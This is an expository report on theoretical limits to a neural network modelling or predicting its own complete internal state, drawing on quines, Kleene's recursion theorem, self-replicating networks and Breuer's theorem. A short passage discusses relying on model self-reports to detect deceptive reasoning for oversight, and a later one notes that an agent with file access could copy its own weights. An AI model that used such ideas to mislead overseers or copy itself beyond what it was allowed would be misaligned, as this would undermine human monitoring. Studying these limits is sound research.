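# Theoretical limits on a neural network predicting its own complete internal state

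## What would it mean for a network to predict its own complete internal state?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many simple units. Training, rather than a programmer, determines how strongly the units influence one another. Some networks also produce information about themselves. A chatbot can state how it reached an answer, and researchers have built image classifiers that output both a label for the picture and the values of their own inner units. There are several arguments from logic, computer science and information theory that no system could have complete knowledge of itself, whatever its size or training. These arguments concern different kinds of self-knowledge, so we need to define some terms before explaining what each would rule out.

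### Inside a transformer

A network's units are arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Most large language models use the transformer, an arrangement of layers that *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. This list has 768 numbers in GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, and 16,384 in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers and 405 billion weights.

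This vector then passes up through the layers, each of which adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel, because the layers exchange information only through it. The channel is narrow, since a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons below therefore outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

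Every token position has its own stream, and a mechanism called attention moves information between positions. It computes three vectors from each stream, called the query, the key and the value. It then scores the query at the current position against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into proportions, and adds up the values in those proportions. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, which begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", attention can bring information about both the chicken and the road to the position of "it". After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token from this next-token distribution, appends it to the text and starts another forward pass.

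Later tokens never alter the keys and values at earlier positions, so the software stores these in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves that this cache is a complete memory of the text so far. With the weights fixed, the cache and the next token determine both the distribution over the following token and the updated cache.

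The store is large, though. In Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, it grows by 69,632 numbers, or about 136 kilobytes, with each token. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that these numbers can be computed by fixed rules from the residual stream, which takes only 5 kilobytes per token. Software can therefore discard the keys and values and recompute them exactly, although in some layers the keys also require a record of the token's position. Each of the six models they tested produced the same 30 tokens with the store and without it. This is compatible with Pakniyat's proof, since the same information can take up more or less memory, but it means that the count of numbers in memory is a poor guide to how much information they hold.

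### Structure and state

A network's structure is its architecture and weights, which stay fixed while the network runs. Its internal state is the values of all its activations at one moment, including any stored keys and values. Prompting changes the context and the activations but not the weights (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), so it affects only the internal state. If two people talk to the same model at the same time, they share its structure, but each conversation has its own internal state.

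"One moment" is ambiguous in a transformer. Pakniyat distinguishes steps between layers within a forward pass from steps between tokens. A snapshot between two tokens contains the stored keys and values, whereas a snapshot halfway through a forward pass also contains a partly computed residual stream. Either can count as the internal state, as long as an argument uses the same one throughout.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

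A network might describe its own structure, register its own present state, or predict its own future state or output. The everyday phrase "knowing itself" covers all three, but success at one implies little about the others.

A self-description is a record that a system produces of its own structure. It can be true even if the system has not inspected that structure. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer-based language model because it was trained to. According to the regress argument, a complete self-description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end.

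Introspection usually means registering the present state, but researchers disagree about how strict the criteria should be. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) require a report to be accurate and causally linked to the internal state or mechanism it describes. They accept a case in which Google's Gemini correctly judged that its sampling temperature (a setting for how random its choice of tokens is) was low, apparently by examining the text it had just written. Lindsey's criteria would exclude that case because they require the state to influence the report from inside the network, not through earlier output. He also requires the network to represent the fact about its state before putting it into words, a condition that his experiments support only indirectly. Under either standard, the counting argument bears on registering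 the present state because a part of a network has fewer possible settings than the whole.

Self-prediction is a system's forecast of its own later state or output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model did this more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. The diagonal argument applies to self-prediction because one can build a system that does the opposite of whatever it forecasts about itself. An argument from running time also applies, because a network that forecasts its result by carrying out the same computation cannot have the forecast before the result.

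The word "predict" can be confusing here. A language model predicts the next token at every step, but when it is writing, the next-token distribution is its output, not a forecast of it. Self-prediction would mean, for example, stating now how it would answer a question it has not yet been asked. Similarly, *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) describes classifiers trained to "predict" their own hidden activations. The network computes those activations before the last layer estimates them in the same forward pass, so in the terms used here, the classifiers register a present state.

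### Complete and partial self-models

A self-model is a part of a system whose values carry information about that system and are used by the system as information about itself. Without the requirement of use, almost every activation in a network would qualify, because later layers compute their values from earlier ones and so carry some information about them. A researcher can often extract this information by training a simple classifier (a linear probe), but that shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Comșa and Shanahan cite a definition of introspection by the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish that also requires the system to represent its current states in a form it can use to control its behaviour.

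A self-model is complete if the system's whole internal state can be recovered exactly from the self-model's value alone. That state includes the self-model's own activations, since the self-model is part of the system. A self-model that doesn't meet this standard is partial. The classifiers of Premakumar and colleagues have partial self-models by design. In the simplest version, a network for recognising handwritten digits has one hidden layer of between 64 and 512 units, and its output layer gives both the digit and an estimate of each hidden activation. The network does not estimate the activations of the output units that carry these estimates.

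### Bits, entropy and finite precision

Comparing a self-model with the state it represents requires a measure of information. The usual unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A system's entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify which of its possible states it is in.

Take two units, each on or off, which together have four states. Suppose they are both off half of the time, only the second is on a quarter of the time, only the first is on an eighth of the time, and both are on the remaining eighth. An observer who keeps a colleague informed could send two binary digits every time. It is cheaper to send 0 for the commonest state, 10 for the next, and 110 and 111 for the two rare ones. The average message then has ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 digits. For a long series of such messages no code does better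 without losing information, and 1.75 bits is the entropy of the pair. In general, if state *i* has probability *pᵢ*, the entropy is

*H* = Σ *pᵢ* log₂(1/*pᵢ*).

Entropy is highest, here 2 bits, when all the states are equally likely, and zero when the system is always in the same state. It is an average, so a particular state can need more digits, as the rare ones above do, with three each.

Given the residual stream and the token positions, the keys and values in Gemma's memory have zero remaining entropy, however many kilobytes they occupy.

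Counting states in this way requires that their number be finite. Hardware makes it finite by rounding activations, although a neural network's equations treat them as real numbers, whose endless digits could hold any amount of information. Many models store each activation in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different values, so a network with *n* such activations has at most 65,536ⁿ states. For one residual vector in Gemma 3-4B, which has 2,560 numbers, the limit is 2 to the power of 40,960, a number with more than 12,000 digits.

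Pakniyat also arrives at a finite number, but with an argument that does not depend on rounding. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length can receive only finitely many texts. GPT-2-small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts at most 1,024 at a time, which allows roughly 10 to the power of 4,814 full-length texts. If the weights are fixed and each forward pass starts from the text alone, the text determines the activations, so a given stage of the computation can have no more internal states than there are texts.

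### A network with eight units

Numbers this large are hard to reason about, but a network of eight units is small enough to check by hand. Each unit is either on or off, so the network has 2⁸ = 256 possible states. At every step, each unit adds up weighted signals from the units connected to it and turns on if the sum exceeds a threshold. The connections, weights and thresholds are the network's structure, and the current pattern of on and off units is its internal state. If all 256 patterns are equally likely, the entropy of the state is 8 bits.

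Four of the eight units, the model units, are meant to represent the other four, the working units, which produce the network's output. The split can change, for instance to three model units and five working units, but the internal state always includes all eight. A complete self-model in this network would be a setting of the model units from which an observer could work out the values of all eight units.

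### Why a limit would matter

Researchers have begun to treat a model's self-reports, its statements about its own internal state or behaviour, as possible evidence of what it is doing. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) describes the hope that a model could monitor itself and flag deceptive reasoning or misaligned objectives before they lead to harmful output. It also warns that safety strategies built on self-reports could give false assurance if the reports do not track the internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) raises the prospect of questioning models directly instead of reverse-engineering them, but recommends treating their reports as an auxiliary signal rather than an authority.

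Current models give reason for that caution. Lindsey writes that failures of introspection "remain the norm", and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that even accurate reports may not require any real access to internal states. Better training might remove these failures if they come from how developers train models, but no training will remove them if they follow from a theorem about all systems that model themselves. In that case, overseers would have to rely on external measurements for whatever lies beyond the limit.

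However, overseers rarely need the whole internal state. For example, whether a model relied on a hint planted in its prompt is a yes-or-no question, so the answer takes at most one bit. A theorem that rules out complete self-models might not rule out a report that small.

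## Does a complete self-description lead to an infinite regress?

According to the regress argument, nothing finite could hold a complete description of itself, because the series of descriptions within descriptions would never end. The American philosopher Josiah Royce illustrated the regress in *The One, the Many, and the Infinite* (1899). He imagined levelling a patch of English ground and drawing on it a perfect map of England, showing every contour and marking in the country. Because the map is itself one of those markings, it must contain a picture of itself, which must contain a smaller picture, and so on. If any map in the series had no map inside it, the original would be incomplete. Royce used the example to show that one simple plan can require infinitely many parts, and did not conclude that a perfect map is a contradiction.

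As an argument against self-description, the regress needs four premises:

1. A complete description of a system describes every part of the system.
2. The description is itself a part of the system.
3. A description can describe a part only by containing a separate picture of that part, detail for detail.
4. The system has room for only finitely many separate pictures.

The first three premises imply that the description contains a picture of itself, that picture contains another, and so on without end. The fourth premise rules out such a series, so the system cannot contain a complete description of itself. Anyone who thinks a complete self-description is possible has to reject at least one premise.

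### Maps and diaries without end

The conclusion does not apply to Royce's map because premise 4 is false there. Royce assumed that the ground is infinitely divisible, which leaves room for every map in the series.

In a simplified version, England is a line that runs from 0 in the west to 1 in the east, and the map is drawn at one-tenth scale on the stretch from 0.6 to 0.7. A place at position *x* then appears on the map at 0.6 + *x*/10. The map itself appears between 0.66 and 0.67, the map of the map between 0.666 and 0.667, and so on. These stretches close in on a single point, two-thirds, or 0.666… The map shows that point at 0.6 + 0.0666…, which is where it lies. It is the only point on the map that depicts itself. Mathematicians call a value that a function maps to itself a fixed point.

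So a territory can contain a complete map of itself without contradiction, but only if the territory is infinite. Royce relied here on the mathematician Richard Dedekind's definition, under which a system is infinite if all its elements can be paired one to one with the elements of only a part of it. The whole numbers are infinite in this sense because each can be paired with its own even number (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6). A finite system does not allow such a pairing. A network on digital hardware has finitely many activations, each with finitely many possible values, so it cannot avoid the regress in the way that Royce's map does.

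Bertrand Russell applied the same mathematics to time in *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903). He discussed Tristram Shandy, a fictional autobiographer who took two years to write up the first two days of his life and complained that he would never finish. Russell replied that Shandy would leave nothing out if he lived for ever. Shandy writes about the *n*th day in the *n*th year, so he eventually covers every day, including the days he spends writing. On day 366, for example, he is writing about day 2, and he records that fact in year 366.

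However, the autobiography is not complete on any date. After 50 years it covers 50 days, and the backlog grows by 364 days every year. Only the entire endless life matches the entire endless book, and Russell accepted that nothing finite can match a part of itself in this way. Royce had a similar reservation about people. He thought that a self might represent itself completely in its full expression, but not "in our own psychological life from instant to instant". A complete self-model, as defined earlier, has to specify the internal state at one moment, so a record that is complete only over an infinite time would not qualify.

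### A program that prints its own text

A finite system must avoid the regress in a different way. A computer program cannot print its own text just by putting that text in quotation marks after a print command, for the same reason that a finite map fails. The Python command `print('hello')`, for example, prints the word "hello". The command adds nine characters to whatever is between the quotation marks, so the program is always longer than the text it prints. Putting the whole program between the quotation marks only produces a longer program.

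Programs that print their own text do exist, though, and programmers call them quines, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give an example with two lines:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program as a piece of text named `s`. The template consists of `s = `, the two-character marker `%r`, a line break (written `\n` in Python), and a print command. The marker is where a copy of the template itself would have to go.

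In the second line, the expression `s%s` fills in the template `s` with its own text. Python replaces the marker `%r` with that text in quotation marks, with the line break written as `\n`. It also turns `%%` into a single `%`. The template needs the doubled sign because Python would treat a single one as the start of another marker. The result is `s = `, followed by the quoted template and then `print(s%s)` on a new line, which matches all 36 characters of the original program, including the line break.

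The quine shows that premise 3 is false. The template spells out the second line but doesn't contain a copy of itself. Instead, the program puts the template in its output by copying it. Copying takes one step, however long the template is, and doesn't require a further description.

### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s that something like this trick is possible in every general-purpose programming language, not just Python. His recursion theorem applies to any mechanical procedure *f* that always finishes and turns the text of any program into the text of a program, perhaps a very different one. For each such *f*, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like *f*(*e*), the program into which *f* turns it. The two texts may differ, but the programs give the same output for every input.

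For example, suppose *f* turns each program into one that prints the original program's text. By the theorem, some program *e* behaves like the program that prints the text of *e*. So *e* prints its own text, which makes it a quine. For other choices of *f*, the program can do something else with its own text, such as measure its length or search it for errors. A programmer can therefore write any program as if it already had access to its own complete text.

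To prove this, for any program *u*, let *D*(*u*) be the program that runs *u* on *u*'s own text, treats the output as a new program, and runs that. One can write down *D*(*u*) without running anything. Now let *v* be a program that, given the text of any *u*, outputs *f*(*D*(*u*)), and let *e* be *D*(*v*). Running *e* means running *v* on its own text, which outputs *f*(*D*(*v*)), and then running that output. Since *D*(*v*) is *e*, the output is *f*(*e*), so running *e* amounts to running *f*(*e*).

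The physicist Karl Svozil uses this theorem in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) to argue that any deterministic physical system able to run arbitrary programs can contain a complete theory of itself. His proof applies the theorem to the procedure that turns a number *y* into a program that ignores its input and outputs *y*. Every program has a number that encodes its text, so the theorem yields a program that outputs its own number, and hence its own complete description, whatever input it receives.

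Svozil adds that such a theory is "no entitlement to omniscience". Some of the system's behaviour remains impossible to predict in general, and the system has no general method for discovering the theory from observation. A restriction that matters more here is that an observer cannot learn from the program's output which input it received or how far it has got, because the output is the same for every input. The self-description contains all the rules the system follows, but nothing about what the system is doing at the time.

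### One description, used twice

John von Neumann faced the same problem in the late 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. The machine would seem to need a blueprint of itself that included the blueprint. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes his solution, which has three components and a blueprint. The constructor can build any machine from a blueprint, the copier can duplicate any blueprint without interpreting it, and the controller coordinates the two. The blueprint describes these three components but not itself.

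To reproduce the machine, the controller has the copier make two copies of the blueprint. The constructor then follows one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine, which can then repeat the process. The machine uses a single description both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. The quine's template has the same two roles, since it supplies both the form of the output and the text that fills the gap.

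A neural network can reproduce itself exactly. Norton (2026), in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, implements von Neumann's scheme using weights of −1, 0 or 1 and units that are either on or off, like those of the eight-unit network described earlier. A large fixed network stores a smaller one as data and runs it. The smaller network, which has 143 units and a 3,150-bit description, reads that description once to build a new network and again to give the new network a copy. The offspring has exactly the same weights as its parent and can reproduce in turn.

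Norton also constructs a network of 17,598 units that works as a small general-purpose computer. With a 21-instruction program, it lists all its own units and weights, but not the program or the description it worked from. A 27-instruction program goes back to the start of the description and copies it as well. The output then contains the network, the initial contents of its memory and the description, which is everything needed to set up the same network again. The run takes 1,664,939 steps. Norton proved the results with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

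These constructions depend on things they don't reproduce. The 143-unit network needs the larger network that runs it, just as a Python quine needs the interpreter. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, replies that no organism reproduces everything it depends on either. Viruses, for example, depend on a host for their whole metabolism. This is a reasonable reply if the question is what counts as reproduction. For a complete self-description, it is important to decide in advance what belongs to the system. Norton's larger computer lists all its own units and weights, so the regress does not prevent a finite network from describing its own structure.

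### Networks trained to output their own weights

Norton designed these networks by hand. Eight years earlier, Chang and Lipson had tried to train a network to output its own weights. Such a network cannot have one output for each weight. If its last layer connects each of *A* inputs to each of *B* outputs, that layer alone has *A* × *B* weights, which is more than *B* whenever *A* is greater than 1. Ordinary networks have far too few outputs. Chang and Lipson looked at two image generators with 12 million and 1 million weights, but each produced images of only 784 pixels.

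The network therefore outputs one weight at a time. The input gives the position of a weight, and the output is the network's estimate of that weight. Each weight has its own input line, which carries a 1 when the network should output that weight and a 0 otherwise. Entering the position as an ordinary number would be simplest, but a network's output can change only so fast as its input changes, and neighbouring weights can be very different.

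This makes the original problem reappear at the other end of the network. The network has 20,100 weights and so 20,100 input lines. Connecting these lines to 100 hidden units takes about two million more weights, which would need input lines of their own. Chang and Lipson avoided this by giving the connections random values that stay fixed during training and not counting them as parameters. This fixed random projection makes the design work, but the network then has to reproduce only 20,100 numbers while relying on about two million others. Its self-description would be incomplete even if every estimate were perfect, so the design does not satisfy premise 1.

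Chang and Lipson measured the sum of the squared differences between the weights and the network's estimates of them, which training reduced from 90.16 to 32.10. Dividing by the number of weights and taking the square root gives a typical error per weight of 0.067 before training and 0.040 afterwards. They then alternated training with a step that overwrites the weights with the network's own estimates. After ten rounds, the sum was 0.86 and the typical error 0.0065. This figure needs some caution because overwriting tends to shrink the weights, and a network whose weights are all zero reproduces itself perfectly without learning anything. But with training in between, the weights remained about as large as those of a normal network.

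Chang and Lipson also trained a version that had to recognise handwritten digits. It classified 90.41% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only on that task. As training continued, the network got better at recognising digits and worse at reproducing its weights. They concluded that self-replication takes up a significant part of a network's capacity. How much a network can store per weight is a separate question from the regress, but it matters for learned self-descriptions.

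Later networks achieved much lower errors, partly because their task was easier. *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (Illium, Zorn and colleagues, 2022) describes networks by Gabor and colleagues that reproduce their weights to within 0.0000001. These networks receive each weight's value and position as input and only have to return the value. A network can do this without storing any information about itself, so it is closer to von Neumann's copier than to a network that has learned a description of itself.

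Small errors also matter more when copies make further copies. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (2025) notes that the 2018 quines lost their ability to perform other tasks after some generations because each copy was imperfect. In 2021, researchers reduced this problem by training networks whose replication is robust to small disturbances.

In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, Schmidgall (2021) objects that neural network quines depend on training and copying machinery they don't produce. He trained a network to output the text of the program that trains it, one character at a time. When the text is correct, the program saves it as a new program and runs it, starting the next generation.

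Hintze applied the idea to a small language model with 1,185,409 weights, trained by a program only 1,791 bytes long. In each of three successive generations, Hintze sampled 20 copies of the program from the model, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact. None of the inexact copies produced a working model. The program can be so short because it specifies how to train the weights, not their values. It therefore describes how to make a network of this kind, but it is not a complete description of one network's structure, which would have to include the weights.

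### Programs that simulate themselves

A system can use its own description to simulate itself, as well as to print it. Zhang and colleagues apply Kleene's theorem to this case by letting *f* turn each program into one that simulates it for at most *T* steps. The theorem then gives a program that behaves like a simulation of its own first *T* steps. The limit is necessary because the theorem applies only to procedures that always finish, and simulating a program that never stops would otherwise go on forever.

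A simulation of this kind can contain a simulation of itself, just as Royce's map contains a map. But simulating a step takes at least one step, so the series has to end when the steps run out. A finite system can thus begin the regress without completing it. (What such a simulation costs, and whether it can finish in time to be useful, is a different problem.)

Zhang and colleagues then add a component that evaluates the simulated run and another that rewrites the program in response. They prove that a program of this form can reach any other program text through a finite series of rewrites. Conversely, they prove that any finite, self-contained program that can deliberately rewrite every part of itself must contain a description of its working parts and an interpreter that reads the description. Such a program can contain this self-description, but having it does not ensure that the changes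 are good ones, since no general procedure can decide whether a rewrite is an improvement.

These theorems are about programs in general. The paper's main thesis, which Zhang and colleagues present as a conjecture, is that an AI system can keep improving itself without human help only if it passes an "introspection threshold". They also argue that current language models have not been shown to pass it. They describe this as an assessment of the models' architecture that does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

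The most convincing reason is that models usually lack access to their own weights. Zhang and colleagues find no established evidence that deployed models can read or control their weights, which are far larger than the text a model can process at once. Hintze also notes that a language model normally cannot read its weights. But this depends on how people set up the model. An agent with access to the right files could copy its weights exactly, though the copy would not by itself give the agent a usable description of what the weights contain.

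Zhang and colleagues' other reasons are weaker. They argue that a network can only describe its weights approximately, because weights are numerical and small errors would accumulate. This is true of trained quines like Chang and Lipson's, but not of digital networks in general. A computer stores every weight as a finite string of bits, and Norton's networks reproduce theirs without error. Zhang and colleagues also write that true introspection requires a system to simulate its own self-modelling to an arbitrary depth, which a single forward pass cannot do. Their own theorem doesn't require this, since it concerns a simulation of at most *T* steps. If introspection did require unlimited depth, the regress would return, and no finite system could introspect, whatever its architecture.

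### Why the live state is a different matter

A finite system can describe its own structure partly because that structure stays fixed while the system describes it. Norton's computer needs more than 1.6 million steps to output its self-description, and its weights don't change during that time. But its internal state consists of 2,057 bits that do change as the program runs. The output includes the contents of the memory at the start of the run, but not its contents at the moment the network writes any given part of the output. Similarly, the text that a quine prints does not show how much of it the computer has printed so far.

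Norton's network is deterministic, so someone who wanted to know the state could still use the description to set up a copy and run it for the same number of steps. With a language model, they would need the weights and the text so far. In both cases, the description does not contain the state, and they would have to run the computation again to get it.

A network also cannot apply the quine's method directly to its internal state. The method leaves the description out of what it describes, then adds it by copying. This works for text a system produces over time, but a complete self-model has to specify the whole state at a single moment. If the network adds to the self-model a step later, its state has changed too.

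But the regress doesn't prove that a complete self-model of the state is impossible, because premise 3 fails here as well. In the eight-unit network, four model units represent the four working units. An observer who reads the model units already knows their values, so they don't need to contain a smaller model of themselves. The observer still has to learn the values of the working units from the model units, and whether this is always possible depends on how many settings each group can have.

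## Can one part of a network hold the state of the whole?

The four model units in the eight-unit network have 2⁴ = 16 possible settings, but the whole network has 256 states. If the network can reach all 256, each setting of the model units can occur with any of the 16 settings of the working units. An observer who reads the model units then learns four of the eight values and nothing about the other four.

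The same problem arises for any self-model with too few possible values. Suppose a system has *N* reachable states, meaning states it can actually get into, and its self-model has *m* possible values. If *N* is greater than *m*, at least two reachable states have the same self-model value, so the self-model is not complete.

This follows from the pigeonhole principle. The self-model is part of the system, so every reachable state of the system includes exactly one of the self-model's *m* values. There are more reachable states than values, so at least two states must share a value. Someone who knows only the self-model's value cannot tell those states apart.

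The average box holds *N*/*m* states, so at least one box holds that many or more. Because the state determines the self-model's value, the information still missing after reading the self-model, measured in bits, is the entropy of the state minus the entropy of the self-model. If all 256 states of the network are equally likely and the self-model has 4 bits of entropy, 8 − 4 = 4 bits are missing, which is the information needed to choose among 16 candidates. The proof doesn't depend on how a network computes or how it was trained, so training can help only by changing *N* or *m*.

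### Completeness requires redundancy

Copying changes *N*, the number of states the network can reach. Suppose that three model units each copy a different one of five working units, and assume for now that the copying is instant. The working units can still form 2⁵ = 32 patterns, but each pattern now determines the model units as well, so the network has 32 reachable states instead of 256. The model units can form eight patterns, each consistent with four network states, because the two uncopied working units can each be on or off.

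If four model units copy all four working units, each state the network can reach produces a different pattern in the model units. An observer who reads on, off, off, on from the model units knows that the working units have the same pattern, and so knows all eight values. This self-model is complete, but it limits the network to 16 of its 256 possible states, because the eight units store the same 4 bits twice.

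A part can hold the state of the whole only if the part's value fixes everything else in the system. The model units could hold a scrambled version of the working units instead of a literal copy, as long as each working pattern had its own code. A self-model can also be much smaller than the rest of the system if the rest is redundant. For example, if two of five working units always match two of the others, the five have only eight possible patterns, and three model units are enough. Gemma's recomputable keys and values are redundant in this way. Training can also simplify a network, as it did with the classifiers that learned to estimate their own activations.

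In practice, a copy in the eight-unit network is one step old, because a unit has to receive a signal before it can respond. If the working units have no outside input, someone who knows the weights can still calculate their current pattern from the previous one, so each reading fits only one state. But if one working unit also receives a new input bit at every step, the same previous pattern can lead to two current patterns, and a reading can fit two states. A self-model that is complete without outside input may therefore become incomplete when the network receives input.

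### Breuer's theorem

Physicists face the same problem when an observer tries to measure a system that includes the observer. Szangolies (2018), in *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, traces such arguments back to 1950, when the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no physical system can perfectly predict its own behaviour. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The observer can be a person or a measuring device, and this report also treats a part of a network as an observer.

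In *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements*, Mayburov (2012) explains the theorem using two maps. The restriction map takes a state of the whole system and keeps only the observer's part. The inference map takes the observer's state and gives the states of the whole system that are compatible with it. In the eight-unit network, restriction means reading the model units, and inference means listing the candidate states of the whole network.

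The theorem also assumes proper inclusion, which means that the whole system has at least two different states, A and B, with the same restriction. To tell them apart, the observer would have to be in a different state for each, but its state is the same in both cases. An observer outside the system would not have this problem, because A and B could affect it differently.

Proper inclusion can fail even when the observer is smaller than the system. Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, argues that some states must be indistinguishable because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. This is correct if the rest of the system can vary while the observer stays the same. That condition fails in the network with four copied units, where no two reachable states have the same reading even though the model units make up only half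 of the network. The network is consistent with Breuer's theorem because its reachable states do not satisfy proper inclusion.

Breuer's theorem holds in both classical and quantum physics because the proof requires only that the observer's state be part of the system's state. In a classical system, restricting the system's state to the observer means keeping the quantities that belong to the observer and dropping the rest. In a quantum system, it usually means averaging over everything outside the observer. The theorem also holds whether the system changes according to a fixed rule or partly by chance, because the proof compares states at a single moment. It therefore still applies to a language model that chooses its tokens at random.

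However, the theorem guarantees only that some pair of states is indistinguishable, so an observer may still identify many other states exactly. Suppose that the three model units copy the last three of five working units only when the first two are both on, and otherwise stay off. Each model unit's threshold must be high enough that it turns on only when all three of its inputs are on. There are still 32 reachable states and eight readings, but seven of the readings now identify the whole state. For example, if the model units are on, off, on, the working units must be on, on, on, off, on. The remaining reading, with all three model units off, leaves 25 candidates. Plain copying never identifies the whole state, but it always leaves only four candidates. If all 32 states are equally likely, plain copying leaves an average of 2 bits of information missing, compared with 3.6 for this scheme.

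The theorem also does not imply that any particular fact is unknowable. Three model units could copy any three of the five working units, and could cover all five in turn by following a fixed schedule. Szangolies compares such limits to the horizon on Earth, because a person walking towards it sees new land ahead but loses sight of the land behind.

In Mayburov's quantum example, an observer records whether a particle's spin is up or down and ends up in a different state in each case, so it can distinguish the two. But the spin can also be in a superposition, a combination of up and down, and many different superpositions leave the observer in the same restricted state. Breuer (1996), in *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements*, showed that a measuring device cannot determine whether the joint state of itself and the measured object contains interference terms, which distinguish a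 superposition from ordinary uncertainty between up and down. Chen and Tumulka (2025) proved more broadly that, in a suitably large range of possible quantum states of the universe, no observation can distinguish typical states from each other.

Hansen and Wolf (2018), in *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem*, object to Breuer's practice of replacing each statement about a system with the set of states in which the statement is true. They argue that this loses information, because every statement that a theory rules out is replaced by the same set, the empty one. They also doubt that a formal state can fully express what people mean when they say they have observed something. This doubt may be a problem for a theory of human observers, but it matters less for neural networks, because a network's self-model consists of activations by definition. Like Breuer, Aerts (2018) concludes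 in *Undecidable classical properties of observers* that no observer can perfectly observe its own state, but uses a diagonal argument instead of proper inclusion.

### Identifying a machine from its behaviour

In the examples so far, the observer knows how the system works and wants to know its state. In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore asked instead what an experimenter could learn about the workings of a sealed machine by giving it inputs and recording its outputs. His machines have finitely many states and a fixed rule for moving between them. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) explains that Moore proved no finite set of experiments can identify such a machine. Other machines would have given the same results, though a further experiment would distinguish them from the one being tested.

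If a machine has a button and a lamp, and the lamp has stayed off for 1,000 presses, the simplest explanation is that the machine has one state and its lamp never lights. But a machine with 1,001 states could count the presses and turn on the lamp at the next one. Moore's proof applies the same reasoning to any record of inputs and outputs. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* concludes that experiments can establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but not a maximum. One can still assume that the simplest machine is the right one, but *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) stresses that this is always a hypothesis.

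The proof depends on being able to propose ever larger machines, so it doesn't apply if the experimenter already knows the maximum number of states. It also doesn't apply to knowledge from sources other than experiments, such as a blueprint. Quines and Norton's networks, for instance, don't have to infer their structure from experiments.

Moore also studied a problem closer to registering an internal state. As *Empirical logic of finite automata* describes it, an experimenter has a black box with a known description but an unknown initial state. For some machines, one test makes another impossible. Suppose a machine stores two bits. Pressing the left button displays the first bit and erases the second, while pressing the right button displays the second and erases the first. The experimenter can learn either bit but not both. According to *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* (2007), Moore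 was trying to formalise the uncertainty principle of quantum physics. Digital networks can avoid this problem because copying an activation leaves the original unchanged, but they still need room for the copies.

### Does another layer of monitoring help?

*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) extends Moore's result to physical systems in general, including systems that observe themselves. In its model, a system exchanges information with its surroundings through a boundary that carries a limited number of bits. To interpret these bits, the system needs a reference frame, a physical standard of comparison such as a metre stick. The model represents a reference frame as a component that reads and processes some of the bits on the boundary.

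According to their Theorem 1, a system cannot use such a component to determine any of the following:

1. the component's own size, the number of possible inputs it can distinguish, or its complete input-output function;
2. the same facts about any other component of the system;
3. the size or input-output function of a component in another system;
4. the size or input-output function of a component in a separate part of the same system.

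Fields and colleagues prove the first clause by counting bits. A component needs more binary parts to process its input than there are bits in the input. Suppose it reads 10 bits and has 1,000 parts, each on or off. It reads too few bits to inspect all 1,000 parts, so they conclude that it cannot count them. Without knowing its own architecture, it cannot determine its complete input-output function either. The second clause holds because a component cannot read all the bits that another component reads. The last two hold because the inside of another system, or of a separate part, lies beyond the boundary.

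This count explains why a component cannot discover its own structure by inspecting itself more convincingly than it supports the whole theorem. Ten bits are too few to inspect 1,000 parts at once, but they are enough to write the number 1,000, so a component could hold the correct figure for its own size if it got that figure from somewhere else. Also, if the component is an ordinary feedforward network, its weights and 10 input bits fix the values of all 1,000 parts. Those parts then have at most 1,024 joint states, so the redundancy exception applies again.

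Fields and colleagues also derive the theorem for classical systems from Moore's result, by treating a system as an experimenter on itself. This derivation avoids the problems with the bit count but applies only to what the system can infer from a finite number of observations.

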